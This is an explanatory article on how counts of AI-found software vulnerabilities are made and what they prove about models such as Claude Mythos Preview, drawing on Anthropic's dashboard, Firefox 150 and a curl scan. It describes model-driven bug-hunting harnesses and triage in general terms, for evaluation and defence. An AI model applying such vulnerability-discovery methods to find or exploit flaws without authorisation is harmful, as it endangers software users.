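# Vulnerability counts as evidence of AI cyber capability

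## How a vulnerability count is made and what it is taken to prove

A vulnerability count is the number of security flaws that a person, team or tool has found in software. Every large program contains bugs, or errors, and most cause only minor problems, such as a frozen window or a misprinted date. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone cross a security boundary the software should keep, for instance by reading another user's files or taking over a machine remotely. Researchers have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and by running automated tools. Fuzzers feed a program enormous numbers of malformed inputs and watch for crashes, while static analysers search source code for likely errors without running it. By 2026, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, were finding vulnerabilities in large numbers, and the companies that build them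 had begun to publish totals as evidence of what the models could do.

Three such totals date from spring 2026. On 7 April, the AI developer Anthropic announced an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), a technical post the company published the same day, reported that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) credited an early version of the model with finding 271 vulnerabilities fixed in version 150 of the Firefox browser. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress update of 22 May, reported that the company and about fifty partner organisations had used the model to find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

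### One finding, from suspicion to public record

The software and flaw in this example of how a vulnerability comes to be counted are invented, but the steps follow Anthropic's published procedure. Suppose a photo-sharing site uses a small open-source library to read the image files its users upload and make thumbnails of them. Each file includes, near its start, a number specifying how many colours the image uses. The library sets aside room for 256 colours, then copies in as many as the file specifies without checking that they fit.

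The search starts with a harness, the software that gives a model tools, targets and instructions and filters its output. Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and ask the model, in effect, to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranks each source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants scores 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet might score 5. Separate copies of the model then work on separate files, which makes them less likely to report the same bug hundreds of times. The copy working on the colour code identifies the missing check and hypothesises that an image that declares 300 colours will make the library write past the space it has set aside.

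A candidate is a suspected vulnerability that a tool or model has reported and nobody else has checked. A total can include candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that its Claude models have produced, before any triage.

To test its idea, the model builds an image with 300 colours and runs the library on it under a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. The sanitizer halts the program and identifies the line that wrote out of bounds. The image is now a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw can be triggered. It is not yet an exploit, a working attack that uses a vulnerability to gain something the attacker should not have. Using the 44 surplus colours to control the photo site's server would take much more work and might be impossible.

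The model writes up the bug, with steps to reproduce it and a severity rating of "high". Before any person looks at the report, another copy of the model checks whether the bug is real and interesting. Carlini and colleagues use this filter to drop technically valid findings that are minor problems in obscure situations.

People then triage the candidates, checking whether each is real, new and serious. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to do most of the triage for its work on open-source software. A reviewer reproduces the crash and rates its severity afresh, and someone checks that no fix already exists. A candidate that the reviewer accepts as a real vulnerability is called a true positive, and any use of that term should say who made the judgment. A tool's precision is the share of its reported findings that are true positives. Its recall is the share of the vulnerabilities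 present that it finds, which is much harder to measure because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a real program contains.

The firm reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software, who decides what to fix. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company, as a general rule, to sending only findings that a human researcher has confirmed, but some maintainers ask for the raw findings, and Anthropic sends them those directly, false alarms included. Until the report arrives, the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. For reports made before 1 January 2027, Anthropic's deadline for going public is 90 days after the report arrives. For later reports, it aims for 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. OpenAI also has a disclosure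 policy, the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, for flaws it finds in other people's software.

The maintainer of the image library may disagree about how severe the flaw is, so it could now have three ratings: "high" from the model, "medium" from the firm and "low" from the maintainer. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer. Someone may also compute a CVSS base score, a number from 0 to 10 based on fixed properties of the vulnerability, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. The fix is one line of code. The maintainer releases it in a new version, with or without a public security advisory, and the photo site stays exposed until it installs the update.

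The last step is to record the vulnerability in a public register. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is an entry with a unique identifier in the international list of disclosed vulnerabilities. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can issue one. Many CNAs are software suppliers; others are research groups, national response teams or firms that run bug bounty schemes. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) gives the first opportunity to assign an identifier to the CNA whose remit best fits the product, which is often the supplier. The CNA must determine that a vulnerability exists, but it should normally accept a supplier's finding that one does. It does not have to wait for a fix. Once it has made the identifier public, it has 72 hours to publish the record.

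### A different total at every stage

Anyone can stop and count at any of these points. Anthropic (2026) does so at all of them, on a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 the totals were these:

| Stage | Who acts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | Outside security firms | 6,009 |
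| Reported to maintainers | Outside firms and Anthropic | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | Maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | Maintainers | 629 |
| CVE records issued | CNAs | 230 |

Any of these rows could be given as the number of vulnerabilities Claude has found, and the largest is 165 times the smallest. Not every row is a subset of the one above it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without a firm's review. The firms count a finding as real even if it turns out to have been reported already, or if the maintainer will not fix it because, for example, the affected code is rarely reachable. Many findings carry a different kind of identifier, a GitHub Security Advisory. There were 503 of these, and one finding can have both kinds.

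Counts of patches and CVE records lag behind the other totals because reviewers have limited time and maintainers need weeks to write patches. A low count therefore partly reflects how recently the search took place. Some fixes also go out with no advisory. Totals can also fall. Anthropic's November figures for reports and acknowledgements were lower than October's because the company had found that many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another and had stopped counting the duplicates.

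The three totals from the spring come from different stages of this sequence. The April "thousands" come from an early stage, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found, and the model itself had rated the severity of most of the findings. Mozilla's 271 had all been fixed in a released browser, which puts them near the end. The May figure combines the work of about fifty organisations on their own software.

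### What people have used the totals for

When Anthropic cited thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), it also warned that such abilities would soon spread to others and said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it gave selected partners access so that they could repair their software first. The developer Simon Willison quoted the total the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) and accepted the restriction.

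However, Anthropic's case never rested on the count alone. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks had concerned them most, and that its skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for the limited release. The company has since eased its restrictions, and by October 2026 it was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for one of three tiers of access.

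Others soon cited the numbers. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Bob Latta, members of the US House of Representatives cited the thousands of zero-days when they asked the National Cyber Director for a federal plan to handle a flood of AI-found flaws and for wider but controlled access to the tools for trusted defenders. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers plead for AI vulnerability disclosure plan*, the letter dates from 13 May and thirty-five members signed it. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) used the same claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, to illustrate how AI might endanger financial stability by exposing weaknesses in widely shared software at many institutions at once. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which opened the programme to about 150 more organisations in June, cited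 the ten thousand flaws in its first paragraph.

Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) relied on Anthropic's account of a large number of critical zero-days in judging the risk to banks, but warned that the available information came only from the company's own announcements and might partly be commercial positioning. The bank also defined a zero-day by when an attacker exploits it, whereas Anthropic used the word for any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers, so there can be thousands of zero-days in Anthropic's sense without a single attack. Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that Anthropic had reported its successes without the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. Without that rate, they argued, the public could not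 tell whether the examples were representative, and so had little basis for assessing the decision to hold the model back.

### From a total to a capability

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, often use published vulnerabilities, so a model may be reproducing an answer from its training data. Mythos Preview was also scoring close to the maximum on many benchmarks. Carlini and colleagues reason that a zero-day is better evidence of capability because nobody had written about the flaw, so the model must have found it. The search also turns up flaws that maintainers can fix.

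As far as it goes, this is a good argument. It shows that a particular discovery did not come from memory. When Mozilla published its total on 21 April, it went further and judged the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, a verdict that drew on the Firefox team's long experience of such researchers' work as well as on the number. A reader who has only the number needs six premises to get from "the model found N serious vulnerabilities" to a conclusion about how capable, or how dangerous, the model is:

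1. Each item in the total is a vulnerability and not merely a bug.
2. Each item is distinct from the others and new to the people responsible for the software.
3. Each item is as severe as its label.
4. An attacker could use it.
5. The items that nobody has checked resemble the ones that somebody has.
6. The total reflects the model, and not the budget, the choice of target or human help.

Any of these can fail, and the failure can leave the total too high or too low. If the only program that uses the image library opens just the pictures supplied with it, no outsider can slip in the malicious file, and a total that includes the bug is one too high. If a reviewer dismisses the bug for that reason but overlooks the photo site, which passes strangers' uploads to the library, the total is one too low. Misjudging whether bugs are distinct can also raise or lower the total. The same missing check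 might surface through three image formats and be counted three times, while a single report on "colour handling" might bundle four errors that need separate fixes.

A vulnerability's severity rating is different from its usefulness to an attacker, though a label such as "critical" can sound like a prediction of harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes the ability to discover a vulnerability from the ability to exploit it, because an attack needs both. The 44 surplus colours may end up in memory that nothing else uses, in which case a "high" rating overstates what an attacker could gain. Or they may supply the missing step in an attack that combines several minor flaws, none of which would be included in a count of severe vulnerabilities.

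When most findings are unchecked, any estimate of how many are false alarms depends on how the checked ones were chosen. Anthropic gives priority to findings of high and critical severity. The unchecked findings will include more false alarms than the reviewed ones suggest if the model's evidence is strongest for severe flaws, and fewer if the model tends to overreach when it reports them.

The last premise differs from the other five because a total can correctly count serious flaws and still mislead about the model's capability. A weaker model could reach the same total with enough money for repeated runs, a neglected target and skilled people to build the harness. A stronger model might find almost nothing if it were stopped after a few runs or used on software that experts had already searched thoroughly.

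## Which bugs count as vulnerabilities

Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability depends on the definition. The most widely used one, from the CVE Program, covers any weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means to read data, alter it or stop the software from working. It also covers any set of conditions that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" makes this second part very broad. For example, a bug that let strangers into a private album on a photo site would qualify even if the site had never promised in writing to keep them out.

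Under the programme's rules for CNAs, the organisations that issue CVE records, behaviour with no effect on security should not count as a vulnerability. The rules also generally exclude the theft of a computer, a flood of traffic that overwhelms a server, and a well-understood risk that an authorised user accepts by changing a setting. Unsafe default settings should count, especially surprising ones, although a CNA may exempt defaults that are widely known and consistently documented. Much of this calls for judgement, and a CNA that still cannot decide after an honest effort should issue the record.

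Under these rules, CNAs should normally accept a supplier's word that a bug is a vulnerability, but if the supplier says it isn't one, whoever reported it can dispute that. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, gives a stricter summary of the counting rules, in which the supplier or maintainer must acknowledge the harm to security before a bug qualifies.

Individual organisations can be narrower still. OpenAI (2025), which is the CNA for its own products, issues records only for exploitable, important flaws that outsiders report. Its policy excludes misconfigurations and "defence-in-depth" fixes, which strengthen a second barrier behind one that still holds. It also excludes jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to break its rules, and most flaws on the company's own servers. So a serious flaw in one of those servers could clearly be a vulnerability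 and still never appear in a count of CVE records.

### Security boundaries and threat models

A security boundary separates people who may do something from people who may not. Developers describe their boundaries in a threat model, which states what kind of attacker they have in mind, what that attacker controls and what the software should protect. Andrew Nesbitt compared several in *not a security issue* (2026). The threat model for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, treats data arriving from the network as untrusted, but the operating system and the developer's own code as trusted. A web request that takes over the server therefore crosses a boundary, while malicious code written by the developer does not. Google's Chrome browser does not try to defend against someone at the keyboard who can already run programs as the user.

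The same kind of crash can count as a vulnerability in one project and an ordinary bug in another. The most critical flaw that Carlini and colleagues report from OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, lets an attacker crash the machine. The attacker sends crafted network packets that make the system try to write to an address that refers to nothing. If a malicious server causes the same kind of error in curl, a program and library that other software uses to transfer data, curl's disclosure policy will usually class the flaw as an ordinary bug. Its maintainers reason that such a server could do as much harm by stalling or by sending enormous amounts of data, and that applications should be able to survive a crash. Both classifications are reasonable, because an operating system crash stops every program on the machine, whereas curl's users have to plan for failed downloads anyway.

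Written policies now affect AI tools directly. When Nesbitt ran AI scanners over curl's code, they read and applied the project's list of exclusions, classifying several crashes as "real bug, worth fixing" but outside the policy. He got more noise from comparable scans of projects without a written policy. The same model could therefore produce different totals for two projects with identical flaws if only one has written exclusions.

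### Five findings in curl

In spring 2026 the curl project accepted an offer, made through the Linux Foundation, to have its code examined with Claude Mythos Preview. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. He never received access to the model himself, so someone who already had it scanned the code and sent him a report dated 6 May. The report covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

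Stenberg linked the full report, *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06* (2026), from his post in July. The model had read about 64,000 of the lines one by one and searched the rest for suspicious patterns. These were the five findings:

| Finding | What the model described | Model's severity | How it checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Some versions of curl accept a setting meant to reject revoked proxy certificates, then ignore it | Low | Ran a test program |
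| F2 | A transfer that reuses an SSH connection skips its own check of the server's identity | Not rated separately from F4 | Read the code |
| F3 | A transfer that reuses certain encrypted connections skips its own security checks | Low to medium | Read the code |
| F4 | A transfer with one person's SSH key can run over a connection opened with another's | Medium | Reproduced the flaw |
| F5 | Two threads can alter a shared list of secure websites at once and corrupt memory | Medium | Read the code |

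After some hours of work, the curl team accepted one of the five findings as a vulnerability. Stenberg called three of the others false positives because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings. He called the fourth "just a bug".

Only F3 remained. Some connections, including many used for email, begin in plain text and switch to encryption through a command called STARTTLS. If one transfer opens such a connection with certificate checks turned off, and an attacker impersonates the mail server, a second transfer that requires strict checks could reuse the open connection without checking the certificate. The project's advisory, *wrong STARTTLS connection reuse* (2026), rates the flaw as low severity and credits Nesbitt, "powered by Mythos", with reporting it.

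Stenberg does not say which of his verdicts applies to which of the other four findings, but the report and curl's manual partly explain the verdicts. Arch Linux's *CURLSHOPT_SHARE*, a copy of one of the manual's pages, warns that threads running at the same time must not share the list of secure websites, and F5 occurs only if they do. For F1, the model identified that the manual limits the settings to certain encryption libraries, but it kept the finding because curl accepts the settings with other libraries without an error.

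In the report, a finding counted as "confirmed" only after the model had traced the dangerous value to outside input, ruled out earlier checks and protective data types, established that normal versions of curl contain the code, and stated the consequence concretely. These tests all concern the code. The curl team rejected three findings because the documentation tells users not to rely on the behaviour, which the tests did not cover. "False positive" here means that the team thought the behaviour broke no promise to users, not that the model had imagined it.

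A different team might have kept more than one. The model tested F4 on a server that accepted only Alice's key, and a transfer using Bob's key succeeded by reusing her connection. In the same release, curl accepted a similar flaw, described in *incomplete mTLS config matching in conn reuse* (2026), in which it reused connections even though settings for the client's private key had changed. That flaw involved a different protocol, TLS, and the two cases may differ in ways that justify different verdicts. Still, a service that transfers files for many customers through one pool of connections would have good reason to care about F4, even if it isn't classified as a vulnerability.

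The report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found them very well explained, with "barely any false positives". He had expected a much longer list of vulnerabilities and concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he allowed that the model might do better on other code. His project had received many invalid AI-written reports in 2025, but he still judged AI analysers in general "significantly better" than traditional ones at finding security flaws. The scan had not found every vulnerability in curl. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* includes an announcement of twenty-two vulnerabilities for the October release, one of them rated high.

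The twenty bugs are good evidence that the model could read a heavily tested program and find errors in it. One acceptance out of five is weak evidence that it was worse at judging which errors the maintainers would consider vulnerabilities, because the sample is so small.

### What a sanitizer can prove

A model might invent flaws, but most of the bugs Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, and they argue that tools such as AddressSanitizer "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They reported 112 bugs to Firefox that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all were true positives. They had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg, a widely used video library.

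AddressSanitizer places forbidden zones around blocks of memory and halts the program when it reads or writes inside one. A model cannot argue its way past this check, however persuasive its report. If the alarm sounds, the program really did misuse memory when it processed that input. For bugs, which is the word Anthropic used, the argument is sound. A vulnerability requires more, and the image library from the earlier example shows where the gap lies:

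- **The memory error is real.** The sanitizer halts the library on an image with 300 colours, and that settles the matter.
- **An attacker can reach it.** The alarm is the same whether a program passes the library strangers' uploads or only its own built-in pictures.
- **The maintainer accepts it as a security flaw.** If the library's manual tells programmers to check every file before passing it in, the maintainer may regard the missing check as the photo site's mistake.

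The Firefox result is impressive partly because browsers routinely process pages from strangers, so an attacker can reach a memory error that a web page can trigger.

The curl scan found two real bugs that set off a sanitizer's alarm but did not count as vulnerabilities. In one, a configuration file with 150,000 form entries exhausted the memory curl uses to track nested function calls. In the other, a range of very large numbers in a web address caused an overflow. Both need a user to run curl with an attacker's command or configuration file. Curl's policy excludes such cases because anyone who can arrange that could have the user run something far worse, so the model left both out of its five vulnerabilities. Neither bug corrupts memory, so both are milder than most of the errors Anthropic had in mind.

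A memory-error detector would not have flagged the one flaw that curl accepted, because reusing the wrong connection doesn't misuse memory. Logic errors like this are common. The scan report sorts many of curl's past vulnerabilities into recurring types, and by its approximate figures, 47 entries are memory errors and 77 are logic errors, such as accepting the wrong certificate or sending a password to the wrong site. Counting only findings backed by a crash would let in few made-up bugs, but it would miss many of the flaws that make software insecure. Anthropic chose to concentrate on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify, so its early results are weaker evidence of how well the model finds other kinds of bugs.

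In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck lists questions that maintainers are well placed to answer: whether an attacker can reach the component, whether the flaw lies outside the project's security boundary, and whether it is just a bug. Running a sanitizer does not settle any of these questions.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model writes a small test program that passes 300 colours straight to an image library's colour routine, and the program crashes. In the real library, an earlier routine might reject any file with more than 256 colours, so no image could cause the crash. Several projects refuse such reports. Django, a web framework, rejects reports that pass unsafe input to an internal function and then claim the function is vulnerable, and the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *cve criteria* place functions marked as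 internal outside the supported security boundary. curl also excludes flaws in its own test code. But the crash is still worth investigating, because if another path reaches the colour routine without passing the earlier check, the flaw is a vulnerability.

A flaw that requires administrator rights may give an attacker little, because someone who already controls a computer can usually read its files or replace its programs without any bug. Stenberg describes a dispute over such a flaw in *a CVE dispute* (2026). When the host name in a web address began with a dot, curl could accept a certificate that did not match it. The internet's naming system does not allow such names, so an attacker would normally have to alter the victim's computer to make one work, and would also need to run an impostor site with a suitable certificate. The curl team fixed the bug in December 2025 but declined to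 issue a CVE record. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes for the CVE Program. In June 2026 MITRE sided with curl because the attack required an attacker who already had privileged access to the victim's computer.

That reasoning fails where a product is supposed to restrain even the people who control it. The CVE Program's rules give the example of a device designed to start only with known-good components. A way around that defence is a vulnerability, even if the attack requires physical access to the device. Similarly, if customers of a shared service administer their own accounts, a bug that lets one customer's administrator read another customer's data should count as a vulnerability.

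Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability can also depend on documentation. Nesbitt compares two functions that do not behave as documented. One is supposed to return an empty value after an error but stops the program instead, which is normally just a bug. The other is supposed to make text safe to display on a web page but does not, which is a vulnerability because programmers relied on it for protection. A function documented as unsafe is behaving as described, so responsibility for safety passes to the developers who use it. Under the CVE Program's rules, if a function can be used safely, each program that uses it unsafely has its own vulnerability.

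This gives suppliers some influence over their own totals. Fedora's copy of a patch for a 2023 curl vulnerability shows that the patch added the warning about sharing curl's list of secure websites to the manual. When the model reported a related flaw three years later, the manual already ruled out the use that would expose it. Such a warning helps programmers who read it, but users of a program whose author did not read it face the same danger as before.

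### Broad and narrow definitions

People who favour a broad definition worry more about dismissing a real flaw, which can let an attacker in, than about an unnecessary update, which wastes some hours of work. Maintainers also cannot see how others use their software. Stenberg says the curl team rates flaws "from a pure curl point of view" because it does not know its users' circumstances.

A harmless bug can also become a vulnerability when the code around it changes. The FFmpeg flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe began in 2003 as a harmless mistake in how the program marked unused parts of a video frame. In 2010 someone reorganised the surrounding code, which turned the mistake into a vulnerability that reviewers and automated tests missed for another sixteen years. This is a good reason to fix bugs that pose no present danger, and to record doubtful ones where other people can find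 and discuss them.

The argument for a narrow definition is that each record creates work for other people. Stenberg estimates that curl has around thirty billion installations, and every new CVE record prompts security teams around the world to check and update their copies. His team informally rates flaws that need a chain of very unlikely conditions "lower than LOW" and issues no record for them. Maintainers also have limited time, so serious cases wait longer when doubtful ones fill the queue. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 so that its team could recover from the number of reports it had been receiving.

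Both sides have a stake in the count, since a supplier that issues its own vulnerability records looks better with fewer of them and an AI developer advertising its model looks better with more.

Much of the disagreement fades once the decision to fix a bug is separated from the decision to count it as a vulnerability. curl's policy is to fix every known bug, and the team had fixed the host-name error before the dispute over its status began. Under such a policy, a narrow definition leaves few bugs unfixed. It can still harm people who install only updates that come with a security notice, since they may keep running the faulty version for years. Missing a vulnerability can do serious harm, which justifies fixing a doubtful bug. But fixing the bug doesn't make it more likely to be a vulnerability, so the potential harm is no reason to count it as evidence of a model's capability.

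## What counts as one vulnerability, and why CVE records multiplied

Once a team has accepted a bug as a vulnerability, it has to decide whether it has found one or several. The usual test is whether developers could fix each flaw without fixing the others. The CVE Program recommends a separate identifier for each "independently fixable" vulnerability and a single identifier for errors that depend on each other. In its example, a program writes past the end of a buffer only when a number first grows too large for the space that holds it, so the two mistakes count as one vulnerability.

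Suppose the image library from the earlier example reads three file formats, and an image with 300 colours crashes it in all three. If the code for every format passes its colours to one shared routine, a single check in that routine fixes the crash, so there is one vulnerability. If the code for each format has its own copy of the routine, each copy needs its own check, so there are three vulnerabilities, although an attacker gains no more than in the first case.

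When a flaw affects several products, the number of CVE identifiers depends on whether the products share the faulty code. Ten apps that include the same flawed library share one identifier, but if ten programmers each made the same mistake in their own code, each flaw should get its own. Uncertainty can lower or raise the total, because a CNA should issue one identifier if it cannot tell whether two flaws can be fixed independently, but two if it cannot tell whether two products share the faulty code.

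What counts as one vulnerability is largely a matter of judgement. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may later merge two records or split one, and a weakness that survives an incomplete fix may get a new identifier or keep the old one. The number of records can therefore change even when nobody has found a new vulnerability. The counting rule has also changed. In a March 2016 draft, the CVE Program proposed basing the number of identifiers on how many flaws could be fixed independently. Previously, it had based the number on the type of vulnerability.

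A count of separate fixes is useful to the people who have to write them, but it is a rougher measure of skill. A model that finds that a project's code often fails to check lengths can search for the same mistake everywhere and report forty vulnerabilities from one idea. Working out that two harmless-looking errors combine into a dangerous one may be much harder, yet it adds only one to the total.

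### Crashes and their causes

A fuzzer reports crashes, and one flaw can cause many of them. The missing check on colours will crash the image library on a file with 300 colours, a file with 301, and thousands of others. Researchers who compare fuzzers need to group these crashes by cause, but examining each one takes time, so many have relied on automatic shortcuts.

Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, measured how far such shortcuts can mislead. They repeatedly ran the popular fuzzer AFL and a variant of it on cxxfilt, a small program that makes the names inside compiled C++ code readable. To find the cause of each crash, they ran the crashing inputs on later versions of cxxfilt and noted which code change stopped it. AFL had labelled 57,044 inputs "unique" because each took a new route through the program, but they all came from nine bugs.

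A second shortcut, stack hashing, groups crashes that share the same last few function calls. It did much better but still produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, about 66 times the actual number. One bug accounted for 31,103 inputs and 362 groups.

Stack hashing can also hide bugs. Suppose the image library has one bug in how it handles colours and another in how it handles captions, and both damage the same area of memory. If the crash comes later, when the library writes the thumbnail, the last few function calls are identical and the two bugs look like one. In the cxxfilt experiment, about 16% of the groups mixed inputs from different bugs. Only two inputs triggered the rarest bug, and both were grouped with inputs that triggered other bugs, so anyone who kept one crash from each group could have missed that bug.

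The experiment covered one program, and Klees and colleagues acknowledge that one code change may have fixed more than one bug. Neither limitation comes close to explaining the gap between nine and 57,044.

Counting each "unique" crash as a separate bug can reverse a comparison between two tools. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel et al., 2024) re-examined MemLock, a 2020 fuzzer designed to catch programs that exhaust their memory. On three test programs, MemLock produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL, but grouping the crashes by cause showed that AFL had found four bugs and MemLock three.

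Language models usually explain the flaws they report, which gives a reviewer more to compare than a list of function calls. But two copies of a model can describe the same missing check so differently that reviewers don't realize the reports match. Anthropic's removal of duplicates from the November figures shows that it had this problem on a large scale. Its candidate vulnerabilities may also include several entries for the same flaw.

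### The Firefox 150 figures

Mozilla's total of 271 bugs is the best documented of the spring announcements, but several other figures for Firefox are in circulation, and they count different things. Mozilla's official advisory for the release, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150* (2026), lists only 43 CVE records. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published two weeks after the announcement, explains why.

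Mozilla usually gives each externally reported bug its own CVE record but groups the bugs its own staff find. Three grouped records for Firefox 150 cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in all. That is more than the 271 attributed to Mythos Preview because Mozilla's security team also uses fuzzers, manual inspection and other AI models. If all 271 are in these three records, the other 45 came from elsewhere.

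The advisory's headings suggest that Mozilla grouped the bugs by the software versions they affected. One record covers bugs fixed only in the newest versions of Firefox and the Thunderbird email client, while the other two also cover older editions that Mozilla still supports. This grouping departs from the CVE Program's recommendation to assign one identifier to each independently fixable flaw, but CNAs don't have to follow that recommendation.

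Three more records credit Anthropic staff "using Claude from Anthropic". Those bugs come from a batch that the company's researchers sent to Mozilla a couple of months earlier, and Mozilla does not include them in the 271.

The largest figure, 423, is the number of security bugs that Mozilla fixed in all its April releases. People outside Mozilla reported 41 of them, Mythos Preview found the 271 fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla found the other 111 internally. Mozilla says that roughly a third of those 111 were also found by Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, a third were found by other models, and a third were found by methods such as fuzzing. By that estimate, Mythos Preview found a little over 300 of the bugs fixed in April.

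| Figure | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| 271 | Mozilla credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the security bugs it fixed in Firefox 150. |
| 316 | Three CVE records for Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs that Mozilla found itself, with or without AI. |
| 3 | Three other records for Firefox 150 credit Anthropic staff using Claude, for bugs they had reported earlier. |
| 423 | Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its April 2026 releases, whoever or whatever found them. |
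| 41 | People outside Mozilla reported 41 of those 423 bugs. |

It would be an exaggeration to say that AI found 423 flaws in Firefox, but it would be much less accurate to put the model's contribution at three, the number of records found by searching the advisory for "Claude".

Even the figure of 271 needs care, because it counts what Mozilla calls security bugs. In its advisory, Mozilla says that "some" of the grouped bugs showed signs of memory corruption, and it presumes that attackers could have exploited some of them with enough effort. Mozilla gave 11 of the 271 its lowest rating, which it uses for bugs that are "far from causing user harm", such as a safe crash. Someone using a stricter definition might not count all of these bugs as vulnerabilities.

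Still, a change in counting cannot explain the jump, because Mozilla's monthly figures count bugs throughout, regardless of how many CVE records it issued for them. The figures were mostly between 20 and 30 in 2025, rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and reached 423 in April.

### Findings that somebody else already had

A finding can be a separate, genuine vulnerability and still not be new. Around early September 2026, Garrity reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of its findings and found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger then listed 202 findings as fixed and marked only two as duplicates. Anthropic later discovered many more duplicates among its reports.

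In some of these cases the maintainer may have noticed the flaw unaided, and in others another researcher found it first. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, published in June, mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security firm AISLE found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Delays in reporting make such duplicates more likely. By September, Anthropic had sent maintainers less than a tenth of its candidates, and Garrity expected more of them to turn out to be already known as they waited.

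Whether to count a rediscovered flaw depends on what the total is meant to measure. Rediscovery can be good evidence of capability. A model that finds a flaw by reading the code has achieved just as much if someone at another company found the same flaw a week earlier, though it has achieved less if it could have read that person's report or seen the patch. But rediscovering a flaw that already has a fix gives the software's users no added protection, so it doesn't belong in a count of flaws the model helped remove.

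According to VulnCheck, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of details it was not ready to disclose, which gives it a way to show when it held a finding. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash, which shows the company had written it by the time the hash was published. This can settle who found a flaw first, but it does not show that the flaw is real.

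Adding up totals from different companies is also unsafe because they may count the same flaws. By an older estimate, other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure alongside a recent case in which three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks. Attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed disclosure date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public. If several companies run similar models over the same popular software, the old estimate is probably much too low for their findings.

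### Who issues CVE records and what they gain

Someone other than the AI company has usually had to issue a CVE record, which may make it a better unit than the company's own total, but how much better depends on the issuer. The number of organizations that can issue records, called CNAs, grew quickly after a decision by the CVE Program in 2016. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports 458 of them in 40 countries by mid-2025. In the paper's large dataset, which runs to January 2025, 214 suppliers had issued 29,821 records, or about 140 each, while four bug bounty firms, which connect suppliers with people who look for flaws, had issued 3,692, or more than 900 each.

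A supplier that becomes a CNA has the first say over flaws in its own products and can publish an advisory with the CVE identifier already included. For a finder, a CVE record is a public credit that others can look up, and they may use it instead of judging the quality of the work.

Schloegel and colleagues examined what this did to research on fuzzing. Of the 150 papers they surveyed, 59 claimed at least one CVE record, and together they claimed 662. Authors often tried to get as many as they could, because reviewers expected to see an effect on real software. Schloegel and colleagues picked 35 of the papers at random and followed up all 339 records claimed in them:

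| Outcome | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and fixed or at least acknowledged | 145 | 43% |
| Still reserved, with no public details | 88 | 26% |
| Ignored by the maintainers | 69 | 20% |
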